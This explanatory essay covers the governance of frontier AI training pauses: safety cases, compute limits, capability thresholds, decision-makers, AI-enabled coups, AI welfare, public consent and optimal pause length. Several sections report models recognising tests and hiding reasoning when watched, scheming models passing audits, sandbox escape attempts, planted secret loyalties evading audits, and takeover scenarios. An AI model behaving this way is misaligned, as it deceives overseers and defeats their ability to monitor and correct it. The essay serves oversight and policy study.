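On 28 September 2026, during its second pause, OpenAI published guidelines titled *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. They call for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI describes full safety cases as "an aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

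The technical part covers alignment, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists the main requirements. Staff and AI agents should check the training data. The programs that score the model should penalise attempts to exploit a task and should not see the model's chain of thought. Developers should also measure how often the model recognises that it is being tested, and set a rate at which development may not continue.

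The requirements for containment and monitoring mostly build on what OpenAI did during its pauses. Teams should keep attacking the sandbox with versions of the model saved during training, and an urgent alert should pause the run automatically. The company should store records of the agents' actions in a form nobody can alter.

Under the operational part of the guidelines, staff should record dissents and hold "pre-mortems", in which they imagine that the run has gone badly and work out why. The document should list the remaining risks, and the company must be able to pause a run or return to an earlier version. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist approve the run. The guidelines also call for investigating misalignment incidents and publishing the findings.

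thezvi thinks that full compliance would be a large improvement but would still not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He wants a model's attempt to misbehave to count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it or the model gives up. This would matter in the 30-day example, because a developer that counted only successful escapes could describe a month of failed attempts as a clean record.

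The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment. By 18 November OpenAI also required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before it reached customers, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). OpenAI had resumed its most capable training on 1 October, three days after publishing the guidelines, while still working on a framework to codify them. It could probably have documented its new containment in that time, but three days is far too short to build and test a full safety case.

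### Limits on research compute instead

In August, AI Futures Project thought a strict version of safety-case regulation was the best system in principle. Several outside assessors would estimate the risk from each company's operations over a coming period, and the government would set a maximum for the weighted average of their estimates.

In the group's example, a full-speed intelligence explosion would carry a 75% risk of an AI takeover, and regulation could reduce this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three frontier companies, that maximum would be roughly 1% a month for each. At exactly 1%, the three would together reach a takeover risk of 40% in about 17 months. By comparison, American aviation rules limit the chance of a catastrophic failure condition to one in a billion per flight hour.

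By the end of November the group had decided against this approach for now, in a post titled *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, prefers limits on the compute that companies use for AI research. He thinks disputed judgements about whether to block a model are unavoidable, given the current science of risk assessment.

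The August proposal had already named several weaknesses. The system needs competent assessors who can withstand company pressure, and a government willing to listen to them. A hostile government could use a subjective estimate to punish a company it disliked, whereas a compute limit applies to every frontier company equally. Companies would also have more reason to keep next month's risk low than to do alignment research whose benefits come later.

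Auditors can check a compute limit by inspecting how a company uses its chips, without first agreeing whether its model is scheming. Limiting research as a whole matters more than delaying one training run. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week pre-training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because other research continues, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. He expects that keeping Anthropic's 14-day waiting period throughout an intelligence explosion would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. These figures come from the group's own model and are very uncertain.

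AI Futures Project acknowledges that a fixed compute limit has a serious drawback, because most of the time it gains comes at lower levels of capability and the group would rather gain it near the end. The limit also gives a company no particular reason to withdraw a model it has caught trying to align its successor to itself. Safety cases are better suited to that decision, so a developer could use a compute limit to control its overall pace and still require a safety case for each major run. Lifland supports mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block models, but he objects to making such judgements the main way to slow development.

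### Capability thresholds and a limit relative to people

Amodei wants the law to block training or deployment when a model passes certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. The case for thresholds is that they restrain the models most likely to be dangerous, whereas a compute limit also slows harmless research. The Carnegie Endowment adds that if-then commitments let developers plan which safeguards they need and by when. Under Amodei's legislative principles, companies would also assess risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally.

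In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi asks who would audit the assessments and decide whether they were good enough, since a company could follow the required format while avoiding the difficult questions. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but thezvi finds no explanation of how the company would discover this.

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a different kind of threshold in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable, but developers would have to demonstrate sufficient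 safeguards before passing each threshold.

Altman and Brockman would measure progress mainly by perplexity, together with other tests. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the correct tokens probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

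Perplexity is a convenient but incomplete measure. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that it is hard to compare between companies and does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculates its figures with internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. Perplexity also does not directly measure how far a model's abilities exceed a person's, which is what the proposed limit is about.

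Altman and Brockman want the criteria for the first threshold to focus on monitorability, which would be easier to use in a short window. A developer could test how often monitors detect a model's plan to cheat, and require a minimum detection rate before resuming training. But their proposal does not specify a level for the first limit, a verifier or a penalty. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" in a post that NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces.

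### Who would decide

| Proposal | Who decides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training guidelines | Research lead, head of safety and chief scientist | All three work for the company |
| OpenAI's framework for dangerous capabilities | Company leaders, with oversight by a board committee | The leaders can reject their safety advisers' recommendation |
| AI Futures Project's risk limit | The government sets it; outside assessors estimate the risk | The estimates may be wrong |
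| AI Futures Project's compute limit | The government sets it; auditors check it | It ignores how safe a particular model is |
| Amodei's law | Government, with power to block models | Officials must make disputed technical judgements |
| Altman and Brockman's limit | Companies agree on standards; "society" settles the final limit | No procedure for society to decide |
| Emergency order | President or prime minister | The leader may put winning the race first |

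Company leaders can decide the fastest and know the most about the model, but they also gain the most from proceeding. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and leaders may accept or reject them. thezvi would give the board and technical staff a veto over training as well, so that approval does not rest with one level of management. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), Google DeepMind's framework relies on internal councils, while Anthropic's provided for taking high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body.

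Internal checks depend on people who can disagree without losing their jobs. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack. One of them, Tomek Korbak, believed the reason was his warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited a "significant breach of trust" and denied that raising safety concerns played any part. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, but the dispute may discourage colleagues from signing a dissent. OpenAI has also split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. Before a pause, a company should know who will write the safety case and who will argue against it.

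Embedded evaluators can supply a more independent judgement, although they cannot stop a run. OpenAI lets Apollo publish unfavourable findings but can redact confidential evidence behind them. According to thezvi, Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Decision-makers should see the unredacted evidence.

Companies that made the decision jointly would risk breaking competition law. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, existing exemptions give only partial protection, so the companies would need the government's involvement or a new law. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027. It could write common criteria for the decision, but a body the companies control would not satisfy people who distrust them.

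An agency would have more authority over companies than evaluators do and could apply the same rule to every company. A court might also become involved, since Florida's attorney general has asked for an emergency order halting ChatGPT's development until third parties approve its safeguards. To rule on that request, a judge would have to weigh the kind of technical evidence that specialists dispute.

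An elected government has a better claim than a company to make a decision that could change everyone's future. OpenAI partly agrees. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* quotes the company as saying that whether to proceed to fully autonomous self-improvement must depend partly on "informed democratic choices". But an elected leader may not want restraint. President Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. So a company that leaves the decision to the president should still keep the right to stop its own run.

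### Deciding on inconclusive evidence

After a few months, the developer will probably have fixed some problems and found no proof of scheming, but will still be unable to rule it out. OpenAI faced a version of this with Astra. Testers found that the model could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told somebody was reading it. 80,000 Hours says the testers told OpenAI they could not establish whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

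Even when a model is probably safe, no one may be able to show that it is. *AI companies are unlikely to make high assurance safety cases* gives the example of an 80% chance that scheming isn't a problem. Suppose a safe model always passes an audit and a scheming one passes half the time. A pass then lowers the chance of scheming only from 20% to about 11%. To lower it to 1%, a scheming model would have to pass only about 4% of the time. An audit is unlikely to be that reliable if a scheming model can recognise that it is being audited.

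The rule should therefore specify in advance what an unclear result means. OpenAI handled one such result well in August, when it could not tell whether Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level for hacking but strengthened its controls anyway. By 1 September it had concluded that the model met the threshold. Waiting for certainty would have left Astra under weaker controls while staff collected the evidence.

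Before extending a pause, decision-makers should ask which test could change their minds and when it will be finished. If engineers can measure the monitors' detection rate in two weeks, it makes sense to wait for the result. If nobody can name a useful test, more time may still help researchers develop one, but the decision-makers should approve the extension for that purpose and set a date to review it. They should also write down how much a rival's progress influenced their decision, because "the model is safe enough" and "waiting is more dangerous" are reasons for proceeding that need different evidence.

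When the evidence is unclear, reversible steps are the best choice. The developer could resume for a week in a sealed environment, with a limit on compute and an automatic stop if the monitors detect an attempted escape. Releasing the weights or letting the model direct the training of its successor would be much harder to undo, so either should require stronger evidence. A trial run still carries some risk, since a capable scheming model could behave well for a week.

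If the decision-makers cannot agree, the safest default is to continue only what they have already approved. The company could keep serving customers with older models and doing safety research, while the disputed run stayed paused until the next review. Because this default makes it easy to delay a run, each objector should have to state in writing what evidence would change their vote.

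## Power concentration, AI welfare and public consent on the lists

Written criteria and recorded dissents are little help if the people who control a model intend to use it to take power. They also don't settle whether the model has interests of its own, or whether the public has agreed to the risk. Most of the technical lists contain little about these issues. Hobbhahn and Clymer deal mainly with misaligned AI and theft, and the title of Karnofsky's playbook limits it to misaligned AI. Bowman includes an item on AI welfare in each of his first two chapters, and hopes that the biggest decisions will later pass to institutions with "the democratic legitimacy, and the wisdom" to make them. FLI wrote in its 2023 letter that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders".

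Researchers at Forethought, a nonprofit that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, have covered these subjects in more detail, starting with the danger of a coup.

### How AI could help a small group take power

Coups have always needed many people's cooperation. The August 1991 coup in Moscow failed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove this obstacle by doing the work of the soldiers and officials who might otherwise refuse. It identifies three risk factors: AI that is openly loyal to one leader, AI with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to powerful AI.

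In the simplest case, open loyalty, a head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey his orders even when those orders are illegal. Nobody would need to hide this loyalty, since the systems would have been bought to obey him.

A model with a secret loyalty appears to serve everyone while it works for one person. An insider or an intruder could plant the loyalty during training. If the model helps build its successors, it could train the same loyalty into them. Systems in the army and the civil service might eventually all descend from one compromised model.

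Exclusive access to an advanced AI model gives a few people abilities that nobody else can match, for example in hacking, weapons design or strategy. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report on models that companies use internally, describes a hypothetical executive and a few trusted researchers who have unrestricted use of their company's next model. Without oversight, they could begin using it to consolidate their power.

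A safety window makes exclusive access more likely, because the usual precautions against theft leave fewer people who could notice if the company's leaders misused the model. A developer can ease this conflict by tightly restricting access to the weights while still letting several teams and outside evaluators query the model with its safeguards on.

### Which countermeasures fit into months

Davidson and colleagues recommend measures for developers and governments. The last column of the table is an estimate based on how long similar work has taken companies and governments.

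| Countermeasure | Who adopts it | Possible in a few months? |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules that models must not help anyone seize power illegitimately | Developer | Yes, though training models to follow them may take longer |
| Strict control of models without safeguards | Developer | Yes |
| Reports to outsiders on capabilities, model rules and use of compute | Developer | Yes |
| Access to the best models for several independent groups | Developer | Yes, for groups it has already vetted |
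| Audits for secret loyalties | Developer and outside auditors | Only a start |
| Security against tampering, including by insiders | Developer | Partly |
| Contract terms that require these measures | Government | Yes, for new contracts |
| Technical experts in the executive and the legislature | Government | A first team |
| Laws on the legitimate use of government AI | Government | Only if somebody has already drafted them |
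| Military AI from several suppliers, with no one person directing enough of it to stage a coup | Government | Probably not |
| Checks on any single national AI project | Government | Needed before the project starts |

The written rules are harder to write than they look. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, consider an AI that must obey both the US Constitution and the president. The developer must decide in advance how confident the AI has to be that a president's order is unconstitutional before it refuses. Lawyers could draft an answer in weeks, but a president might reject it, and a company under threat from the government, as Anthropic was in February 2026, might give way.

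Secret loyalties are hard for auditors to find. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes tests on models that researchers had given such loyalties. Auditors who could not inspect the models' internals seldom detected the loyalties, although they did better once they knew whom the model served. Checks of the training data reliably found the poisoned examples. A developer therefore needs complete records of its training data before a pause begins, and people who could have planted a loyalty should not be the only ones keeping those records.

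The measures a developer could adopt fastest have a different weakness. They restrain, among others, the leaders who must approve them. A chief executive who logs every use of an unrestricted model gives up some freedom, and will find that easier while the model is still weak. MacAskill and Moorhouse make the same point about countries. Almost every American might now agree that no small group should control the government, but the people who could gain that control will resist the rules once it becomes clear who they are. So even measures that take only weeks are better adopted before the window opens.

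### What companies might owe their models

Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024) argue in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon be conscious, robustly agentic, or both. A conscious system has experiences, which could include suffering. A robustly agentic one pursues its own goals in a sophisticated way, which some philosophers think could be enough to give it interests that matter morally. Long and colleagues think the chance is high enough for companies to start preparing, though they do not claim that either kind of system exists yet.

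Long and colleagues recommend that companies acknowledge that AI welfare is an important and difficult issue, and make sure their models' answers reflect this. Companies should also start assessing their systems for evidence of consciousness and robust agency, and prepare policies for treating them with an appropriate level of moral concern. Transformer's *It’s time to take AI welfare seriously* adds that Long and colleagues want each company to appoint an "AI welfare officer" to take charge of this.

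Bowman recommends something similar in his checklist, in two stages. Before transformative AI, the company should set up at least a small AI welfare programme, make easy changes that seem good on many ethical views, and cautiously try out formal policies. He expects that a company that waits until the issue is pressing will not find a coherent position on it. Once models are roughly as capable as people, their welfare should become a major priority, but any concessions to it must not undermine safety or make the company irrelevant.

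Anthropic has done the most in public on AI welfare. It hired a welfare researcher in 2024, and in May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with a welfare assessment that examined the model's apparent preferences and signs of distress. That August it let some Claude models end persistently abusive conversations. In November 2025 it promised to keep the weights of all publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, and to interview models about their preferences before retiring them. No other leading developer had made a comparable promise by then.

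Keeping old weights is probably the best value among these measures. Storing a terabyte costs about $300 a year at ordinary cloud prices, and a company can never recover a model it has deleted. Old versions are also useful for tracing when a problem first appeared. The main drawback is that the company must protect every copy from thieves.

Naming a responsible person and publishing a statement take days. A first assessment might take a few weeks if the company has someone who knows the subject. Jeff Sebo told Transformer that he was excited about adapting the "markers" method, which researchers use to estimate how likely animals are to be conscious. They look for features that are associated with consciousness in humans and treat each one as evidence rather than proof.

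An assessment of this kind can't settle how a company should act, because basic questions remain open, such as whether a million running copies of one model would count as a million beings or one, and whether retraining a model is more like educating it or replacing it. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest minimum standards for digital minds that can feel, such as being able to express their interests accurately, refuse tasks for good reasons and ask to leave their circumstances. They also consider a right to leave permanently, since a company could otherwise reload a saved copy of a mind that had objected to being reloaded. A company could draft policies like these in a few months, but it would still have to guess which models they should cover.

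### The sceptics' case on AI welfare

The mainstream academic view is that today's language models probably have no welfare to protect. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, for example, thinks consciousness may depend on being alive. A model's self-reports are weak evidence either way, because a system trained on human writing will have learned how people describe their feelings whether or not it has any. Anthropic's interviews with models it is retiring are therefore hard to interpret, though they take little effort.

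Giving AI moral consideration it doesn't deserve can also do harm, and Transformer warns that lifelike chatbots may lead people to do so. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft argued in August 2025 that work on AI welfare was premature and dangerous, partly because it would encourage people to believe their chatbots were conscious and to campaign for AI rights. Such a campaign could make it harder to shut down a dangerous model.

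When only a few months remain, the most relevant drawback of protecting AI welfare is that it can interfere with safety research. If models have interests, alignment audits and experiments with deliberately misaligned models may wrong them, but a company that gave up this work would lose much of its evidence about scheming.

One reader of Bowman's checklist accepted that AI welfare might matter enormously in the long run but objected to how companies approach it. He feared that Anthropic would make sacrifices for AI welfare to keep its own record clean, as companies do when they buy carbon offsets. If those sacrifices made Anthropic less competitive and slightly less safe, he argued, they would raise the risk of a catastrophe far worse than the harm they prevented. He did not object to measures that required little sacrifice.

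Another reader replied that having a lesser goal on the list does no harm as long as somebody keeps the main one in mind. His example was the Norwegian saboteurs who set out in 1944 to destroy a shipment of heavy water for the German nuclear programme. They made a reasonable effort to limit casualties but went ahead anyway, and 14 civilians died. A third reader suggested spending perhaps 2.5% of a company's resources on AI welfare in the absence of outside pressure. If 200 people were working on safety during a pause, that would mean five on welfare, enough for an assessment and a draft policy.

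MacAskill and Moorhouse think some welfare measures could also make AI safer. An AI that can own property, make contracts and sue has more ways to get what it wants without deceiving or fighting anyone. They acknowledge that other rights could help AI systems take over, gradually or suddenly, by giving them more legitimate power. A company couldn't create legal rights during a pause, but it could offer a model something it seems to want in exchange for admitting to hidden aims. The offer would work only if the model believed it, so the company would need a record of keeping promises to earlier models.

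### What would count as public support

Public consent is most prominent in a statement that FLI published in October 2025. Its tens of thousands of signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific agreement that it can be done "safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Under the second condition, even a convincing safety case would not be enough on its own to lift the ban.

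Neither FLI nor the signatories specified how anyone would measure public support. FLI released a poll of 2,000 American adults, 64% of whom said superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. A company or government could repeat such a poll within days, but people answering a general question have not considered a particular model, its safeguards or what a rival country might do.

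A more careful process takes much longer. Ireland's citizens' assembly, which had 99 randomly chosen members, spent five weekends on abortion law between November 2016 and April 2017. The referendum followed in May 2018, a year and a half after the first weekend. A government could hold a faster assembly during a three-month pause if organisers had already chosen the members and prepared the evidence. The members would also need to know what the new model could do, and companies redact that information from their public reports.

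In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a treaty that would turn the ban into law. A coalition led by the United States and China would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations, monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and restrict research that leads towards superintelligence. The halt could last decades, which would leave ample time for public debate. However, the two governments would initially make up the council that runs the agreement, and China's government does not face competitive elections. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would create some opportunities for authoritarian rule, but they think the present course creates more.

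### Decisions that people cannot leave to later AI

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe several situations in which waiting for a superintelligence to solve these problems would fail. The argument for waiting is that a well-aligned superintelligence could solve them better than people can, and that if it is badly misaligned, plans made now won't matter. They accept this argument for some problems. For example, they see little point in preparing now for nanotechnology that will probably arrive late.

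Some problems will arise before AI is capable enough to solve them. For example, a group could use moderately capable AI to seize a country, and would then also control the more capable AI that came later. Other problems involve institutions that AI can't speed up much, since negotiations and terms of office take years. Early rules can also become lasting precedents. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the last major treaty on outer space has barely changed in nearly 60 years, and they expected important new agreements by around 2027.

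Some agreements to share power are possible only while nobody knows who will win the race to superintelligence. Suppose a country has a 20% chance of ending up with all the resulting power, and can exchange that gamble for a guaranteed 20% share. The expected share is the same, but most people value the first part of a fortune more than the last. If the value of a share is its square root, the guarantee is worth √0.2, or about 0.45, while the gamble is worth 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. The country should accept the deal before the race ends. Once it has won, it has no reason to share, so the agreement also has to be one that the winner cannot easily break.

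MacAskill and Moorhouse also recommend agreeing in advance on a trigger point that marks the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI having automated half the work of machine-learning researchers. They worry that otherwise each advance will look too modest to justify a response. Anthropic's claim that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI R&D is the nearest public figure, but it measures something different, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings.

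### A one-month convention

MacAskill (2026), in *Idea*, proposes an international convention that such a trigger would set in motion. A panel of experts, guided by technical benchmarks, would decide when the threshold had been crossed. The United States would commit beforehand to pause frontier development for one month when that happened and to host the convention. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and did not, for example, steal model weights. The note is a rough sketch that MacAskill did not plan to develop further.

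The delegates would draft several treaties at once, on subjects including limits on AI development, new weapons, resources in space, the rights of digital beings, and how to protect democracy once machines can replace soldiers and police. MacAskill would hold the convention at the threshold because delegates could then use much better AI advice and more governments would see the danger. He thinks the leading country will probably be more than a month ahead, so it could pause without losing its lead.

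One month is very short for this agenda. MacAskill compares the convention to the founding of the United Nations, whose charter the United States largely wrote. Delegates in San Francisco finished that charter in two months in 1945, working from a draft the great powers had prepared the year before, and it took effect four months later. Even with AI advice, a one-month convention on half a dozen subjects could do little more than settle the last disputes in finished drafts. MacAskill partly anticipates this, since he expects a scheduled convention to give think tanks a reason to prepare proposals early and says the delegates could extend it.

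He also considers that the United States might refuse, since a country that expects to win everything has little reason to invite others to negotiate. He answers that a pause would make rivals less likely to steal model weights, cut off supplies or attack first, and that political leaders may fear an upheaval that could remove them too. The plan fails if AI improves so fast that the intelligence explosion is well under way before the delegates arrive. A reader added that many leaders don't believe in such an explosion and would see the treaty as a waste of time, although some might concede more because they don't expect to have to keep their promises.

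### Whether these items belong on a short list

Scher and colleagues argue for concentrating on loss of control. They think mass surveillance and AI propaganda could allow an extreme concentration of power, but that humanity would probably survive it. A misaligned superintelligence, they argue, would plausibly kill everyone, leaving nobody to correct the mistake. On this view, a developer with three months should spend them on preventing loss of control.

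MacAskill and Moorhouse reject the idea that the future depends on alignment alone. They also argue that a human takeover could come earlier than an AI takeover, because AI can seize power more easily when people who already have power help it. A critic objected that their paper treats an intelligence explosion as inevitable, and that their advice to get helpful superintelligence sooner would raise the risk of an AI takeover as long as nobody knows how to align such a system. The first objection is only partly fair, since MacAskill and Moorhouse also discuss ways to slow the explosion.

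The choice between guarding against power concentration and guarding against scheming models is less stark than either side suggests, because many of the same defences work against both. People who attempt a coup with AI have to trust it with weapons and secrets, and they cannot easily have other staff watch it without exposing the plot, which a scheming model could exploit. An audit for hidden aims may reveal a model's loyalty to the chief executive, and a log that an executive can't erase is also harder for a model to falsify.

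Work on welfare and public consent overlaps less with the technical work, but it also draws less on the same people. Few philosophers who assess a model's welfare would otherwise be rebuilding a sandbox, and the organisers of a citizens' assembly don't need access to the weights. The main competition is for leaders' attention and a few specialists. For example, the engineers who could log how executives use a model are probably busy protecting its weights. A developer that builds those logs before the pause won't have to choose between the two jobs.

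## Whether a few months are enough

A three-month pause may produce worthwhile audits, tighter security and access logs, but a different length might still be better. Proposals range from a few months to more than 25 years. They differ on how quickly safety research runs out of easy gains, how much harm waiting does and how much risk is tolerable when the pause ends.

### When to stop waiting

Most of the proposals fit a simple rule, which is to keep waiting as long as another month removes more risk than it adds. Researchers use the time to make the AI safer. But waiting also adds risk, because a rival may launch something worse in the meantime and people die of diseases that a safe superintelligence could have cured.

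The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), applies this rule from the standpoint of people alive today. About 170,000 people die every day, and he assumes that the average person has 40 years left. A superintelligence that cured ageing could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would lengthen the average life as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, where *x* is the chance that it kills everyone. Any risk below about 97% would therefore be worth taking. Bostrom compares launching to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal.

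A patient may also postpone surgery until the surgeon improves. Let *p* be the current chance that a launch kills everyone, and *r* the yearly rate at which safety work reduces that chance. Let *m*₀ be today's yearly death rate (1/40) and *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). In the simplest version of Bostrom's model, it pays to keep waiting while

*r* × *p* + *m*₁ > *m*₀ × (1 − *p*).

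The left side is the risk that safety work is removing, plus a small amount for the life people enjoy while they wait. The right side is the chance of dying during the wait and missing a launch that would have gone well.

Bostrom expects safety work to speed up sharply once researchers can study the real system and use it as an assistant, and then to slow down as they solve the easier problems. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls by 70% a year for the first 3.6 months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five years and 2% a year after that. The table shows the results of applying the simple rule to this scenario for a system that starts with a 20% risk. The figures are percentage points for a single month.

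| Month | Risk removed | Cost of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First month of the pause | 1.9 | 0.16 | Wait |
| First month at 25% a year | 0.33 | 0.17 | Wait |
| Last month at 25% a year | 0.25 | 0.18 | Wait |
| First month at 5% a year | 0.04 | 0.18 | Launch |

In the simpler version of the model in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the best time to launch is after about 16 months, when the risk has fallen to roughly 10%. The fuller version, which also discounts the distant future and accounts for people's dislike of gambles, gives the same launch time. For a system that starts with a 5% risk, the paper's tables put the best pause at 3.6 months. If the starting risk is 1%, there is no reason to wait, and if it is 80%, the best pause is more than six years.

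A pause of a few months therefore comes out best if the starting risk is modest, the first weeks with the real system are very productive, and progress then slows abruptly. Without that early burst, the best pause can be much longer. In the simple model, it is more than nine years if the risk starts at 50% and falls by a steady 10% a year.

Bostrom adds practical reasons to keep a pause short and late. If chips and algorithms keep improving during a long halt, capability may jump when it ends. An exemption for national security could push the work into military programmes, and a halt meant to be temporary might become permanent. A leader that pauses only for as long as its lead lasts avoids much of this, because its pause ends when a competitor catches up. People who pause too early may also decide the pause was pointless and refuse to pause again. Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow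 to berth", meaning to move quickly towards the capability and slow down just before full deployment.

### What the case for a short pause leaves out

The best launch date in the worked example still carries a 10% chance that everyone dies. It is the best date only if we consider just the interests of people now alive, as Bostrom does in this paper. He leaves future generations for later work and says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

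The answer changes if future people count fully and the only downside of waiting is a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction from other causes. The best pause is then about 33 years on the same schedule of safety progress, and the launch still carries a risk of nearly 5%. An earlier model, Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), likewise found that a risk of a few percent could easily be rational for humanity to take. It also found that people who cared only about their own survival should accept more risk.

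In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls Bostrom's position accelerationism and finds it abhorrent in present circumstances. A critic might read Bostrom's paper that way because of one result. If superintelligence is five years off, safety improves by 5% a year until then, and the starting risk is 20%, the best policy in the model is to reach superintelligence immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. This advice depends on the burst of progress at the end. If the burst is smaller than Bostrom expects, a developer that hurried will have given up years of preparation for little gain.

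The pauses of 2026 only partly support his view. OpenAI and Anthropic quickly improved containment and monitoring but made much slower progress on working out what a model is trying to do.

Bostrom also considers a decision-maker who doesn't know the starting risk and learns about it from tests. He assumes the tests are fairly crude. They can usually distinguish a terrible system from one that isn't obviously terrible, but they can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. The best plan is then to decide when to launch based on the results rather than fix a date in advance. In one scenario, testing lengthened the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and cut the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another, it shortened the average pause from 6.3 years to 4.2.

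For a company in a race, the main risk of waiting is that a rival launches first. Suppose the chance of that is 2% each month, and the rival's launch is 40 percentage points more likely to end in catastrophe than the company's own. Waiting then adds 0.8 points of risk a month. If the company's own system starts with a 20% risk of catastrophe, the company should wait through the first 3.6 months, when each month removes more than 1.4 points, and then launch, because the next month would remove only about 0.3. If the rival's chance of launching first is 5% a month, waiting adds 2 points a month and the company should not wait at all. This reasoning is probably the best argument for planning a window of about three months. However, it applies to a company that cannot get its rivals to stop, and an agreement that held them back would remove most of the risk of waiting.

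### A year or two

Amodei wanted an extra year or two for alignment. He thinks developers can make the risks "very small" with the right choices, and that they must slow down enough to get through the most dangerous period safely.

A year would allow work that doesn't fit into three months. Fithian estimated that pre-training a model of GPT-6 Astra's size takes four to six months. If so, a developer that found a fault in its training data could repeat the run within a year and still have time to audit the result. With three months, it would have to patch the faulty model or use an older one. A year would also give staff time to replace tests that turned out to be misleading.

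The year would be hard to get, and in the plans Greenblatt compares it would take the US government's help. He estimates the risk of takeover at 7% under Plan A, which provides ten years, and 75% under Plan E, which provides none. These are one forecaster's judgements, and they don't isolate the effect of time, because the plans also differ in political will. Political will determines how much delay people will accept, but also how much they spend on safety and whether their rivals cooperate. A government that secured ten years but neglected safety research could not expect to reduce the risk to 7%.

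If time explained the whole difference, though, and the risk fell by the same proportion every year, it would have to fall by about 21% a year to go from 75% to 7% in ten years. Three months at that rate would lower it from 75% to only about 71%. A short window could do much better only if safety progress were heavily concentrated at the start, as Bostrom assumes, or if AI labour could do years of research in months. Greenblatt and Larsen plan for AI to speed up research this way in their roadmap for a company with a short lead, and still think a takeover is arguably the most likely outcome.

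### Ten years or more

Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project don't expect even a year or two to be enough. Lifland, writing for the group, says nobody is that close to knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, even if AI speeds up the research. He thinks making the risk very small would require slowing down for many years. The American lead over China is far shorter than that, so he concludes that an international agreement is probably necessary. Amodei rarely mentions such agreements, and Lifland takes him to believe that a domestic slowdown could be enough, though Amodei doesn't say so outright.

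AI Futures Project presents its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The American and Chinese governments deliberately slow algorithmic progress, so most of the remaining progress comes from additional computing power.

In Bostrom's worked example, the risk falls to 10% and then barely moves. At the slow rates he assumes, getting to 1% would take about 110 years. If a large research effort could keep reducing the risk by 25% a year after the initial burst, the risk would reach 1% after about nine and a half years, which is why someone might want a decade. The case for Plan A therefore depends on safety research staying productive for years, and nobody has evidence that it would.

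Some people want even longer. Plan S, which the group includes as an alternative to Plan A, aims for more than 25 years, and one of the scenario's authors grants that it might be better. One participant in the discussion would rather severely restrict the supply of compute and let algorithms improve, which he thinks could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thezvi recommends reading the scenario but does not endorse Plan A.

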